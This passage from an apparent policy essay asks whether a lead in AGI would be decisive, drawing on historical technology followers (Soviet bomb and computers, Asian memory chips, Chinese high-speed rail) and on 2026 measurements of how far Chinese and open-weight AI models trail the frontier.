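Graylin argues that the idea of a race to AGI is mistaken because AI development has no threshold beyond which the leader becomes all-powerful. Laboratories keep improving their models, and competitors keep copying them. He notes that in 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. As good models become cheap and plentiful, he expects the advantage to pass to whoever uses them best. Mazarr likewise expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps".

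If they are right, a follower has many small gaps to close, and missing one advance would rarely be fatal. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, however. Graylin says the loudest believers in a decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who want lighter regulation and more public money. He spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China.

Gradual progress can still have sudden effects, as when steadily cooling water freezes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the belief that AI development could reach such a phase change, after which the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. On a smaller scale, Mythos brought a large gain in a particular ability in one release. Mazarr concedes that his analysis would change if a single, profound threshold appeared.

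The lack of a clear finish line could also hurt followers. A government that plans to start racing when AGI is close may not recognise that moment if AI systems become superhuman at one task after another. By the time everyone agreed that AGI had arrived, the leader might have been using it for months.

### What RAND and CNAS recommend

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a plan for the United States that does not depend on knowing whether AGI would be decisive. They argue that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage, is itself a serious danger to the country. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces. The strategy is meant to let the country cope however AGI develops,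 without trying to win the race or slow it down.

The Rideout strategy depends on defences keeping up with a rival's AI. That is plausible if Fearon is right about countermeasures, but doubtful if Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of military progress. A follower with enough industry and military skill could adopt a version of the strategy, since protecting command systems and dispersing weapons doesn't require a frontier laboratory.

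CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. It concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and AGI would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes examines five ways in which AGI could shift power between the United States and China:

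- economic growth and productive capacity
- influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- loss of control over AI systems
- political effects

Stokes doesn't rule out that a lead in AGI could be dangerous. He wants American officials to use a simulated crisis to work out when and how they would intervene to prevent China from building AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which is in effect a fast-follower plan for the current leader. That plan makes sense only if the United States could survive being second and could get hold of the technology. Stokes describes the report's analysis as informed speculation, so its conclusions are better evidence of how careful analysts see the problem than of what AGI would do.

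### If takeoff is fast

Some arguments against a decisive lead fail if takeoff is fast. A leader's advantage, measured in years of ordinary progress, is roughly its lead in calendar time multiplied by the factor by which progress has sped up. This assumes that the calendar lead stays the same and that the follower doesn't speed up until it reaches the point where the leader's speedup began.

| Lag | Normal speed | 10 times faster | 50 times faster |
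|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.25 years | 2.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 100 years |

If followers lag by three months, the top of Graylin's estimate, progress would have to be 80 times faster than normal to give the leader the 20-year advantage that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War, but with a two-year lag, ten times faster would be enough. Followers can tolerate a moderate acceleration only if they stay close behind. The arguments that leads are short and that there is no finish line both hold only if copying remains fast compared with takeoff.

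The diffusion argument also depends largely on a slow takeoff. Followers could not rely on having decades to catch up if AI systems took over the work of adoption, or if the leader gained military dominance before most businesses had reorganised. Even in a fast takeoff, though, diffusion would delay the economic gains if AI remained hard to fit into organisations.

Limits on factories and experiments are a stronger reason to doubt that AGI would be decisive. A software intelligence explosion would improve the leader's ideas much faster than its stock of weapons, so a 20-year lead in design would not immediately become a 20-year lead on the battlefield. This delay would protect followers until robots could expand production quickly, but it would do little against cyberattacks.

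Nuclear deterrence depends least on a slow takeoff. Fearon intends his argument to cover superintelligence, and says it doesn't depend critically on how soon superintelligence arrives. But countermeasures take time to build, so in a fast takeoff a state would have to rely mostly on the submarines, decoys and isolated command systems it already had. A state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally would have even less protection, and would have to hope that the leading AI state could not build weapons quickly or did not want to dominate it.

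## What happened to states that followed in earlier technologies?

States have often copied one another's technology, with mixed results. The Soviet Union succeeded with the atomic bomb, which it tested four years after the United States did, but it fell further behind in computing when it set out to copy IBM's machines two decades later. Japan, South Korea and China each caught up in at least one important civilian industry.

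| Follower and technology | Lag | What happened next | Main means of catching up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, atomic bomb | 4 years (1945 to 1949) | Lasting nuclear power | Espionage, good physicists, a new uranium industry |
| Soviet bloc, IBM-style computers | About 7 years (1965 to 1972) | Lag widened | Published designs, IBM software, smuggled machines |
| Japan, memory chips | Behind in 1976, level by about 1980 | Led the world in the 1980s | Joint research, heavy investment |
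| South Korea, memory chips | 4 years in 1983 | Led the world from the early 1990s | Licensed designs, fast construction, heavy investment |
| China, high-speed rail | 44 years (1964 to 2008) | Built the largest network | Foreign trains bought with the technology |

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet Union shocked American officials when it tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. According to the historian Houghton, American intelligence officers, scientists and politicians had generally agreed that 1953 was the earliest probable date.

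Espionage helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* says that Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote that espionage had let his team bypass "many very labor-intensive phases." The historian David Holloway, profiled by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviets months or even years.

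Yet the Soviet test came almost four years after Beria received the plan, while the Americans took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to their first explosion. The Soviet Union was poorer and had just been devastated by war, but the comparison suggests that the design was not the main obstacle. The project also needed uranium, plutonium and factories to produce them.

Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, objects to accounts that give spies the main credit for the bomb, because Soviet nuclear physics was already strong in the 1930s. The Radium Institute in Leningrad built Europe's first cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and several Soviet physicists had worked in Cambridge. After Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb his top priority, and hundreds of institutes, design bureaus and factories joined the work. A country without such physicists could have done little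 with Beria's plan.

The bomb also suited a planned economy because the state was the only customer, needed few devices at first, and hardly cared what they cost.

### The Soviet copy of IBM's computers

By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was making many kinds of computer, most of which could not run one another's programs. The president of its Academy of Sciences reported that the United States made 22 times as many computers, with 65 times the total power. In *How IBM Won*, Bodrova and Kalinov (2025) conclude from declassified archives that Soviet leaders knew in 1967 that their earlier attempts to close the gap had failed. Soviet leaders chose to copy IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines that IBM had begun delivering in 1965.

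The Soviet Union had good reasons to copy IBM's System/360. It was a proven design with a large library of software, and the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) called the concept sound. The Soviets named their version Ryad, meaning "series", and persuaded five East European allies to help. They planned to start series production in 1970, but in 1967 their factories were not yet making integrated circuits in series.

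By 1973 the Soviet computer programme was at least three years late. The CIA thought Moscow had been counting on 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 and would probably get a few hundred. The ES-1030, a medium-sized model, cost about $1.2 million at the official exchange rate, against $250,000 for its rough IBM counterpart. The CIA suspected that the Soviets had secretly obtained IBM machines, which would have helped them build a prototype sooner. But it noted that having machines to inspect did not reduce the effort needed to get from the laboratory to mass production.

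Software was also harder to copy than the Soviets expected. IBM had written its microcode, the lowest level of instructions, for its own components, so it was practically useless on Soviet ones. In the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Western experts judged that duplicating IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them. Young programmers found the work tedious, and testing a large system was hard to learn from documents.

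Reading about a leader's technology can mislead followers, because they can learn about its ideas without learning which of them failed. Western articles had praised circuit boards with many layers, so Soviet engineers built a large Ryad computer with 12-layer boards. American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar boards, because extra layers meant more defective boards. The Soviets may not have noticed that the Americans had lost enthusiasm for many layers.

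East Germany did better within the same programme. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system without problems and was somewhat faster than its nearest IBM counterpart, though that IBM model was several years older. The East Germans had more experience with high-quality manufacturing and better access to Western technology, so skill probably explains only part of the difference.

The CIA estimated that Soviet-bloc general-purpose computers were about seven years behind in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, implying a lag of roughly 15 years. American intelligence had been badly wrong about the bomb, so its forecasts deserve some suspicion. But Ding, looking back, also told Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that the Soviet economy was not equipped to computerise at scale.

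Historians disagree about whether copying caused the failure. Many blame a government decree of 30 December 1967 for ending independent Soviet computer design. *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2025) examined the text, which became available in 2025, and found that it ordered a large expansion of domestic production as well as the purchase of foreign licences. The plan called for 24,300 computers by 1975, with 40 new plants and 56 rebuilt ones.

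By mid-1969 officials were reporting that the plan was failing, because funding was 2.8 times lower than earlier decisions had promised. Bodrova and colleagues nonetheless think that copying led to the gradual decline of domestic designs. But the Soviet Union was far behind before it copied anything, and the same shortages of money, components and specialists would have hurt an original Soviet design too. The case shows that copying can't make up for a weak industry, but it isn't evidence that a more original strategy would have worked.

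### Memory chips in Japan and South Korea

Japan started from a stronger position. In 1976 its Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought together five electronics companies, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, in a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), or putting very many circuits on one chip. The government paid about 40 per cent of the cost. A joint laboratory worked on problems all five shared, such as how to print finer circuits, while each company developed its own products.

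The companies were aiming at both the current and the next generation of chips. By the time the 64K generation of dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, reached the market around 1980, Japanese firms were at least level with American ones. It's hard to know how much the project contributed, since the companies were already capable and investing heavily in factories. Around 1990 Japan had more than 70 per cent of the world market for commodity DRAM, but its share later fell to about 10 per cent.

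Japan was better at making chips than at using computers. Ding told Schneider that Japan reached about 90 per cent of American productivity and then stalled in the 1990s, partly because its universities trained too few software engineers.

South Korea was the next follower. In 1983 Samsung produced a 64K DRAM, which cut its lag behind the United States and Japan from ten years to four, according to Asia Business Daily's *Lee Byung-chul's Final Battle, 64K DRAM Developed After 9 Years*. It also built its factory in six months instead of the usual two to three years.

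Samsung bought much of the chip technology it needed from abroad. Okuyama (2014), in *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of semiconductors, explains that its founder, Lee Byung-chul, did not want to spend time and capital on basic research while the leaders moved further ahead. Samsung got chip designs for the 64K and 256K generations from the American company Micron, and manufacturing technology from Japan. Buying both generations at once let it prepare for the second while still learning to make the first.

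Samsung would not have caught up through licences alone. According to K-Developedia, a Korean archive on the country's development, private firms expanded their own research because dependence on imported components would limit them. Samsung matched its Japanese rivals' quality at the 4M generation of DRAM. The Elec, a Korean electronics news outlet, reports that Samsung passed them for the first time at 16M and was first to develop 64M and 256M chips. Samsung became the largest DRAM vendor in 1992.

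Japan's trade conflict with the United States helped Korean chipmakers. A 1986 agreement put upward pressure on Japanese chip prices, which made it easier for Korean companies to sell theirs. Samsung also belonged to a large business group that could cover the chip division's losses for years.

This success was narrow. Kim, a researcher at the University of Sussex, noted that Korean firms had reached the frontier in only a small range of products. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that nearly three-quarters of world demand was for other kinds of chips, in which Korea still lagged.

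Shin (2015), who studied why leadership changed hands in the most capital-intensive part of the chip industry, cites an observation by Gerschenkron that may explain the pattern. Latecomers in nineteenth-century Europe were slow to master machine tools, which required special skills, but German blast furnaces soon outperformed English ones. A follower can buy much of what it needs for a capital-intensive industry as new equipment, so its plant may be more modern than the leader's, but it has to learn the rest by practice.

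### High-speed rail in China

Japan opened the first high-speed railway in 1964. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited bids for fast trains on the condition that foreign manufacturers work with Chinese firms and transfer technology to them. The ministry could insist on this because it was the only large buyer in the world's most promising market. Companies including Alstom, Bombardier and Kawasaki agreed, and Siemens joined later. China opened a high-speed line from Beijing to Tianjin in 2008, and its high-speed network has since grown to more than 40,000 kilometres, by far the longest in the world.

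The 44-year lag did little harm because the technology had changed slowly, and a latecomer could still buy trains close to the best available. Japan's first high-speed trains ran at 210 km/h, and the fastest European services in 2008 ran at about 320 km/h.

In Senate testimony, Ding called high-speed rail one of the few areas in which China had deployed a technology on a large scale, and said it was not typical of how China adopted information technology. Like the Soviet bomb, rail had a single state customer, so it offers little evidence about how to get thousands of companies to change how they work.

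### When the leader holds a weapon back

The political scientist Leo Blanken and the economist Jason Lepore have modelled military competition in which states can introduce a new weapon, mimic a rival that has introduced one, or withdraw from the contest. The leader often has the most to lose from a new weapon because it owns the largest stock of the old one. It may therefore wait to introduce the new weapon until a rival has invested heavily in the old type.

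Suppose the leader has a large fleet and 120 to spend on warships over ten years, while its rival has 100 to spend. If the leader introduces a new type at once, its old fleet loses its value and the rival can spend all 100 on the new type, which makes the two sides almost equal. If the leader waits until the rival has spent 60 on ships of the old type, which the leader's existing fleet can match, the rival has only 40 left to compete with the leader's 120. The rival may then withdraw.

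Britain was the dominant naval power in the nineteenth century, but it used part of the fast-follower strategy. It generally preferred to let other countries introduce the ships that would make its wooden fleet obsolete. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, *Gloire*, in November 1859. Britain launched the larger, iron-hulled *Warrior* thirteen months later, and its industrial advantage then allowed its shipyards to outbuild the French.

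In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster and carried far more heavy guns than earlier battleships. It made the battleships Germany had spent years building obsolete, along with Britain's own larger fleet. Germany imitated it, commissioning its first comparable battleship in October 1909, less than three years later, and had to widen the Kiel Canal for the new ships. Britain could hardly have waited much longer to build *Dreadnought*, because the American and Japanese navies were already planning similar battleships.

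*America Needs a New Dreadnought Strategy* (Blanken, 2017) applied the idea to American policy, arguing that slower military research could help prevent the rise of dangerous rivals. The plan works only if no third country introduces the weapon first and the rival doesn't guess what the leader is hiding, since a rival that did would save its money.

### Conditions for catching up

The successful followers all had access to the technology or the knowledge of how to make it. The Soviets stole a bomb design, Samsung bought chip designs, and China demanded technology in exchange for orders. But the Ryad programme also had access, so access was not enough. *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, an American report on export controls, asks whether the receiving country can absorb the technology, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it. The Soviet computer industry did poorly on all three.

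It also matters whether the frontier moves more slowly than the follower can copy. Suppose that copying one generation takes c years, that a new generation appears every g years, and that the follower copies one generation at a time. If c is no longer than g, the lag stays at c. If c is longer, the lag on the nth generation is

c + (n − 1)(c − g).

For example, if a follower takes five years to copy each generation (c = 5) and the leader releases a new one every four years (g = 4), the lag grows from five years for the first generation to nine for the fifth. A follower can avoid this growing lag by working on several generations at once, as Samsung did, or by skipping one, but either approach requires more money and engineers.

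A lag also does less harm when an old copy remains useful. The Soviet bomb of 1949 copied a four-year-old design, but it could still destroy a city. A computer seven years out of date, by contrast, was slower, less reliable and more expensive for every office that used it.

Followers need the industry and skills to use what they copy, which explains much of why the Soviet Union did better with the bomb than with computers. They also need funding that continues when results are late. Stalin and the Samsung group kept paying, but the Soviet computer programme lost much of its promised budget within two years.

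Catching up may now be harder than these cases suggest. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that weapons have become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. They contrast Germany's quick response to the *Dreadnought* with China's struggle to build jet fighters that rival America's. But followers caught up in high-speed trains and memory chips, which are also complex, when foreign companies sold them the know-how. Nobody sold China the know-how for a stealth fighter, so Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest for technologies that the leader is determined to protect.

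### The missing failures

These cases are a poor guide to how often following works, because successes like Samsung get more attention than companies that tried the same thing and failed. Britain's government funded a memory-chip company, Inmos, in 1978 and sold it six years later after heavy losses. Qimonda, a large German maker of DRAM, became insolvent in 2009 when prices collapsed. Both had skilled engineers and access to the technology.

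The conditions above are therefore more useful for identifying what a follower needs than for predicting whether it will succeed. A government that meets them all could still lose to a competitor with more money or better timing. The chip and rail cases also provide little evidence about poor countries, because most poor countries never had the means to try.

### Does AI meet the conditions?

Open-weight models give AI followers better access to the technology than the Soviets had, because copying a computer required a factory for every part. But a model's weights don't show how to train the next one, and Ding noted in Senate testimony that foreign innovations are hard to absorb without the tacit knowledge their makers gained from practice. Having the weights is rather like having an IBM machine in the laboratory, except that a copy is immediately useful. The Soviet trouble with microcode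 may also recur, since a follower that uses different chips from the leader has to adapt the software to them.

Copying seems to have kept up with the frontier so far, if Graylin's estimate of a two- or three-month gap is right. But the frontier moves much faster in AI than it did in railways, so followers have little margin for error. If a follower copies models one at a time, taking six months for each, and leaders release a new generation every eight months, its lag stays at six months. If leaders released one every four months and copying still took six, the follower would finish copying the fifth generation 14 months after its release.

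A leader could also follow Blanken and Lepore's logic by keeping a better method secret while followers spent their budgets on the current one. This would be harder than hiding a battleship design if the leader wanted to earn money from the method, because customers, and therefore competitors, would soon notice the better models. A follower's chips would also keep much of their value under most new methods, unlike Germany's old battleships.

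Countries differ most in industry and skills. China has engineers, factories and a state that can pay for years without a return. A small country might be able to download the same model but have few people who could adapt it. Data centres resemble Gerschenkron's blast furnaces, since a rich follower that can buy chips can build a modern one. Using AI across thousands of organisations is closer to machine tools, because it depends on skills that take years to spread.

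If AGI's main effect comes from a few military or scientific projects, a state could follow as the Soviet Union did with the bomb, by concentrating its best people and ignoring the cost. But if the gains come mostly from diffusion, a government that is good only at crash programmes could copy every important model and still fall behind, as the Soviet computer industry did.

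## Who follows in AI, and how far behind are they?

China is the clearest example of a follower in AI. Its labs stay within months of American labs, and its government's published plans are mostly about putting AI to use. Other countries are much further behind or buy AI built elsewhere.

### China's AI Plus plan

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on AI, and the official summary called for an "application-oriented" approach. Xi Jinping recommended tax incentives, government purchasing and open access to facilities there, among other tools (quoted in Rinehart, 2025, *China's AI Strategy*). Four months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a ten-year plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus.

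The plan covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. It wants China to have become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

China's State Council set a target of over 70 per cent penetration by 2027 but didn't define penetration. *Intelligent everything*, a briefing from Australia's United States Studies Centre, points out that officials have no guidance on how to measure it. Geopolitechs' *China releases "AI Plus" policy* takes the target to mean that AI will be a daily necessity for over 70 per cent of China's people, but it could equally refer to companies or to devices sold.

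The 2027 target is much easier to meet if officials count people rather than companies. The plan's list of smart devices includes phones, cars, home appliances and wearables. Suppose that 80 per cent of adults in a city own a phone with an AI assistant, while 10 per cent of its companies have an AI agent doing useful work. The city has already met the target by the first measure but has barely started by the second. China could therefore reach the easiest version of the target without the reorganisation of work that, on Ding's account of electricity, produces most of the gains.

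The State Council told regions to adapt the plan to local conditions, with the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, coordinating them. It asked for public funding and procurement, faster work on technical standards, national "pilot bases" for AI applications, and investors willing to wait years for a return. It also wanted officials to tolerate more failed experiments.

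Eight Chinese ministries added a plan for manufacturing in December 2025. In *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), they promise to select 1,000 "benchmark" companies. Hao Chen, a Harvard research fellow who studies Chinese industrial policy, says in *Q&A with Hao Chen* (Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia) that the ministries set requirements for individual production processes in industries from shipbuilding to textiles.

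Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard Business School call China an "investor-state" because public bodies buy shares in the companies they want to grow. *The AI Race Goes Global*, the HBS AI Institute's summary of their 2026 working paper, reports more than 2,000 government guidance funds. State-linked organisations accounted for nearly a quarter of the 1,177 generative AI services that the internet regulator had registered by early 2026. Chan adds that robots and other physical forms of AI are a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

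However, the Chinese state spends most on the chip industry and gives less direct help to companies that make models and applications, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. Chips would help China whether it follows or races.

### UBTECH's robots in Liuzhou

Liuzhou is a city with a large car industry in Guangxi, a region in southern China. Its government invested 200 million yuan, about $28 million, in UBTECH, a robot maker based in Shenzhen, to bring it into the local car supply chain. UBTECH also received land and had factories nearby that could use its products. Its Liuzhou plant reportedly made its first Walker S2, a humanoid robot, in June 2025 and its thousandth that December.

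Following can aid diffusion. For example, Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025) describe a team of UBTECH robots that worked together in a factory, running on a model based on DeepSeek's R1. UBTECH could build on an open-weight model that another Chinese company had already paid to develop.

UBTECH's orders are harder to interpret. The company reported more than 800 million yuan of orders for its Walker robots in a release carried by AAP, *UBTECH Humanoid Robot Walker S2 Begins Mass Production and Delivery* (2025). One order, worth 159 million yuan, was for a data collection centre in Zigong. Another, worth 126 million, was for a similar centre in Guangxi, according to TechNode's *UBTECH's Walker series humanoid robot orders exceed 630 million yuan in 2025* (2025). These two orders make up about a third of the total, and they are for gathering robot training data rather than building cars.

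Chan notes that local governments have helped set up data centres of this kind, where human operators guide the robots. Some of UBTECH's demand may therefore come from the same public sector that helped finance its factory. An official counting robots in use could easily include these machines and overstate how much factory work has changed.

Chen says UBTECH has made some progress but needs much more. Humanoid hands are still clumsier than human ones, and models trained on text are poor at measuring distances or predicting where a moving object will go. UBTECH nonetheless aimed to raise its capacity to 10,000 robots by 2026, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). If the technical problems outlast the enthusiasm for humanoid robots, Liuzhou will have paid for unneeded capacity.

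Such bets could be expensive if repeated across hundreds of cities. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* warns that local governments are short of cash and may waste money by competing with one another. China's earlier industrial plans give some reason for optimism. The United States Studies Centre judges that "Made in China 2025", launched in 2015, largely succeeded in electric vehicles, advanced rail equipment and renewable power, with more mixed results in aviation and chips. But those successes were in making products, while AI Plus depends on adoption.

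### Chinese laboratories that want AGI

Some Chinese companies aim for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says China's AI industry discusses AGI less than the American one, but names DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu as exceptions. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology for many industries, and that AGI is not their goal.

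Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, disagrees. Johnson argues that the party-state treats frontier breakthroughs and diffusion through the economy as inseparable parts of one policy, and that AI Plus ties frontier models to China's targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Parts of the plan fit this reading. The State Council asks for new model architectures, better AI chips and very large computing clusters, and it wants AI to speed up major scientific discoveries. But the plan doesn't mention AGI. It sets dates and percentages for adoption but none for frontier capabilities, so officials who follow it will face more pressure to spread AI than to advance it.

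DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), so the Chinese state has a stake in at least one laboratory whose founder wants AGI. Some local governments have also announced policies to promote AGI, although the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. None of this amounts to a national AGI programme with its own budget and deadline.

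Official attitudes can change quickly, too. Rinehart quotes a ChinaTalk report that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature saw AGI as a distant goal. A year earlier, some had cheered for an AGI "moonshot".

### Countries that could not afford the race

The United Arab Emirates, which is rich for its size, tried to build its own models. In May 2023 its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B, an open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 2.4 × 10²³ calculations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released two months earlier, took nearly 90 times as many. On Epoch's index of capabilities, Falcon scored 104 and GPT-4 scored 126.

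Falcon did well for its class, scoring slightly higher than MPT-30B, an open-weight model that the American company MosaicML trained with a little less compute and released a month later. But frontier models kept getting more expensive to train. Epoch roughly estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 2,000 times Falcon's training compute. To keep up with the frontier, a state would have had to multiply its budget many times over in two years.

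Australia must decide whose AI to buy. The United States Studies Centre thinks Australia will have to choose American or other trusted suppliers for telephone networks and data centres, partly because its allies expect it. The choice is less clear for cars, drones and robots, or for software such as DeepSeek's models, where Australia has to weigh security against price and availability.

A buyer like Australia can use a leading American model the day it goes on sale, sooner than any follower can copy it, as long as the supplier is willing to keep selling to Australia.

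Chen sees a third possibility for Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam. They could attract Chinese robotics companies to build factories and pass on their know-how, much as China once did with foreign manufacturers. This would help them adopt AI in industry, but it wouldn't give them a lab that could build a frontier model.

### How far behind are the followers?

Most of the measurements below come from Epoch, whose research on the subject appears on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, and from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. AISI published its figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

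| What the researchers compared | Period | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight and closed models, across many tests | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best Chinese and American models, across many tests | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
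| Open-weight and closed models, hacking tests | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch's four-month figure is based on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day in the period, Epoch found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The time since that date is that day's lag, and Epoch averaged the daily lags.

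The test of "not significantly better" is lenient. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why the two rules give different answers. It scored 151.6 when it was released on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so under the strict rule Kimi was still more than five months behind. The lenient rule could count them as level, because the uncertainty ranges around their scores overlap widely. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4.

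Part of any measured lag is waiting time between releases. Suppose a follower releases a model every four months, and each is three months behind at release. The lag grows to seven months before the next release brings it back to three, so it averages five. If the follower released a model every two months instead, the average would be four.

Chinese models and open-weight models are different groups. Epoch earlier found that open models were about three months behind the frontier on average from January 2023 to October 2025. Its average for Chinese models since 2023, which covers much of the same period, is seven months. Some of the leading open models in that period were not Chinese. Meta's Llama, for example, was the industry standard before Alibaba's Qwen overtook it. The figure for open models therefore made China look closer to the frontier than it was.

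AISI tested AI models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones that suit a technically trained beginner to ones that need a decade of experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months earlier.

The lag was longer on longer tasks. AISI also had models attack simulated company networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks to test on, and because a model can get stuck because of poor planning as well as poor hacking skills.

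AISI described the gap as narrowing, since open models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. Epoch's October figure for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months. The gap may have widened again, or Epoch's tests may be harder for open models than AISI's. A wider gap would be unsurprising, because in April 2026 two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict when open models would match those jumps.

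Other government tests suggest that the leaders are still well ahead. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

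### From third to ninth in two months

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The research company Artificial Analysis soon ranked it third on an index that combines about ten tests, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models in the meantime.

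Rankings exaggerate movement in both directions. A follower that releases a model just before the leaders release theirs looks almost level with them for a few weeks, and then one leader with several models can push it down several places. Kimi K3's fall in the rankings therefore doesn't show that Moonshot slowed down.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. In Moonshot's own published results, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), but Artificial Analysis placed it lower.

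Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). A small percentage gap can still represent a lot of time. On Epoch's index, an eight-point gap is about 5 per cent of the leading score but corresponds to a lag of four months.

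### What a lag in months hides

These figures give the age of the closed model that a follower has just matched, but they don't show how long the follower will take to match the current leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matched a model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 60. If the leader has just made a large jump, a follower can have a short measured lag and still be far behind the leader.

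Public tests probably make the gap look smaller than it is, since developers can tune their models to tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch's four-month gap would give nearly eight months. But the private tests may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies whose hosting makes the models perform worse.

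The measurements also leave out models that the leaders haven't released, so Epoch warns that its index may understate the gap. If a leading laboratory uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a follower that appears four months behind is seven months behind. Followers may also hold models back, but they have more reason to publish a good one quickly, while it still compares well.

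Compute is another hidden difference. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to the 150 that GPT-5 had scored the previous August. Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot used less than a tenth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-5. That suggests efficient training, but a country also needs chips to run its models. If a leader can run a million copies of a model and a follower can run only 100,000 copies of an equally good one, the leader can do ten times as much work even though the lag is zero.

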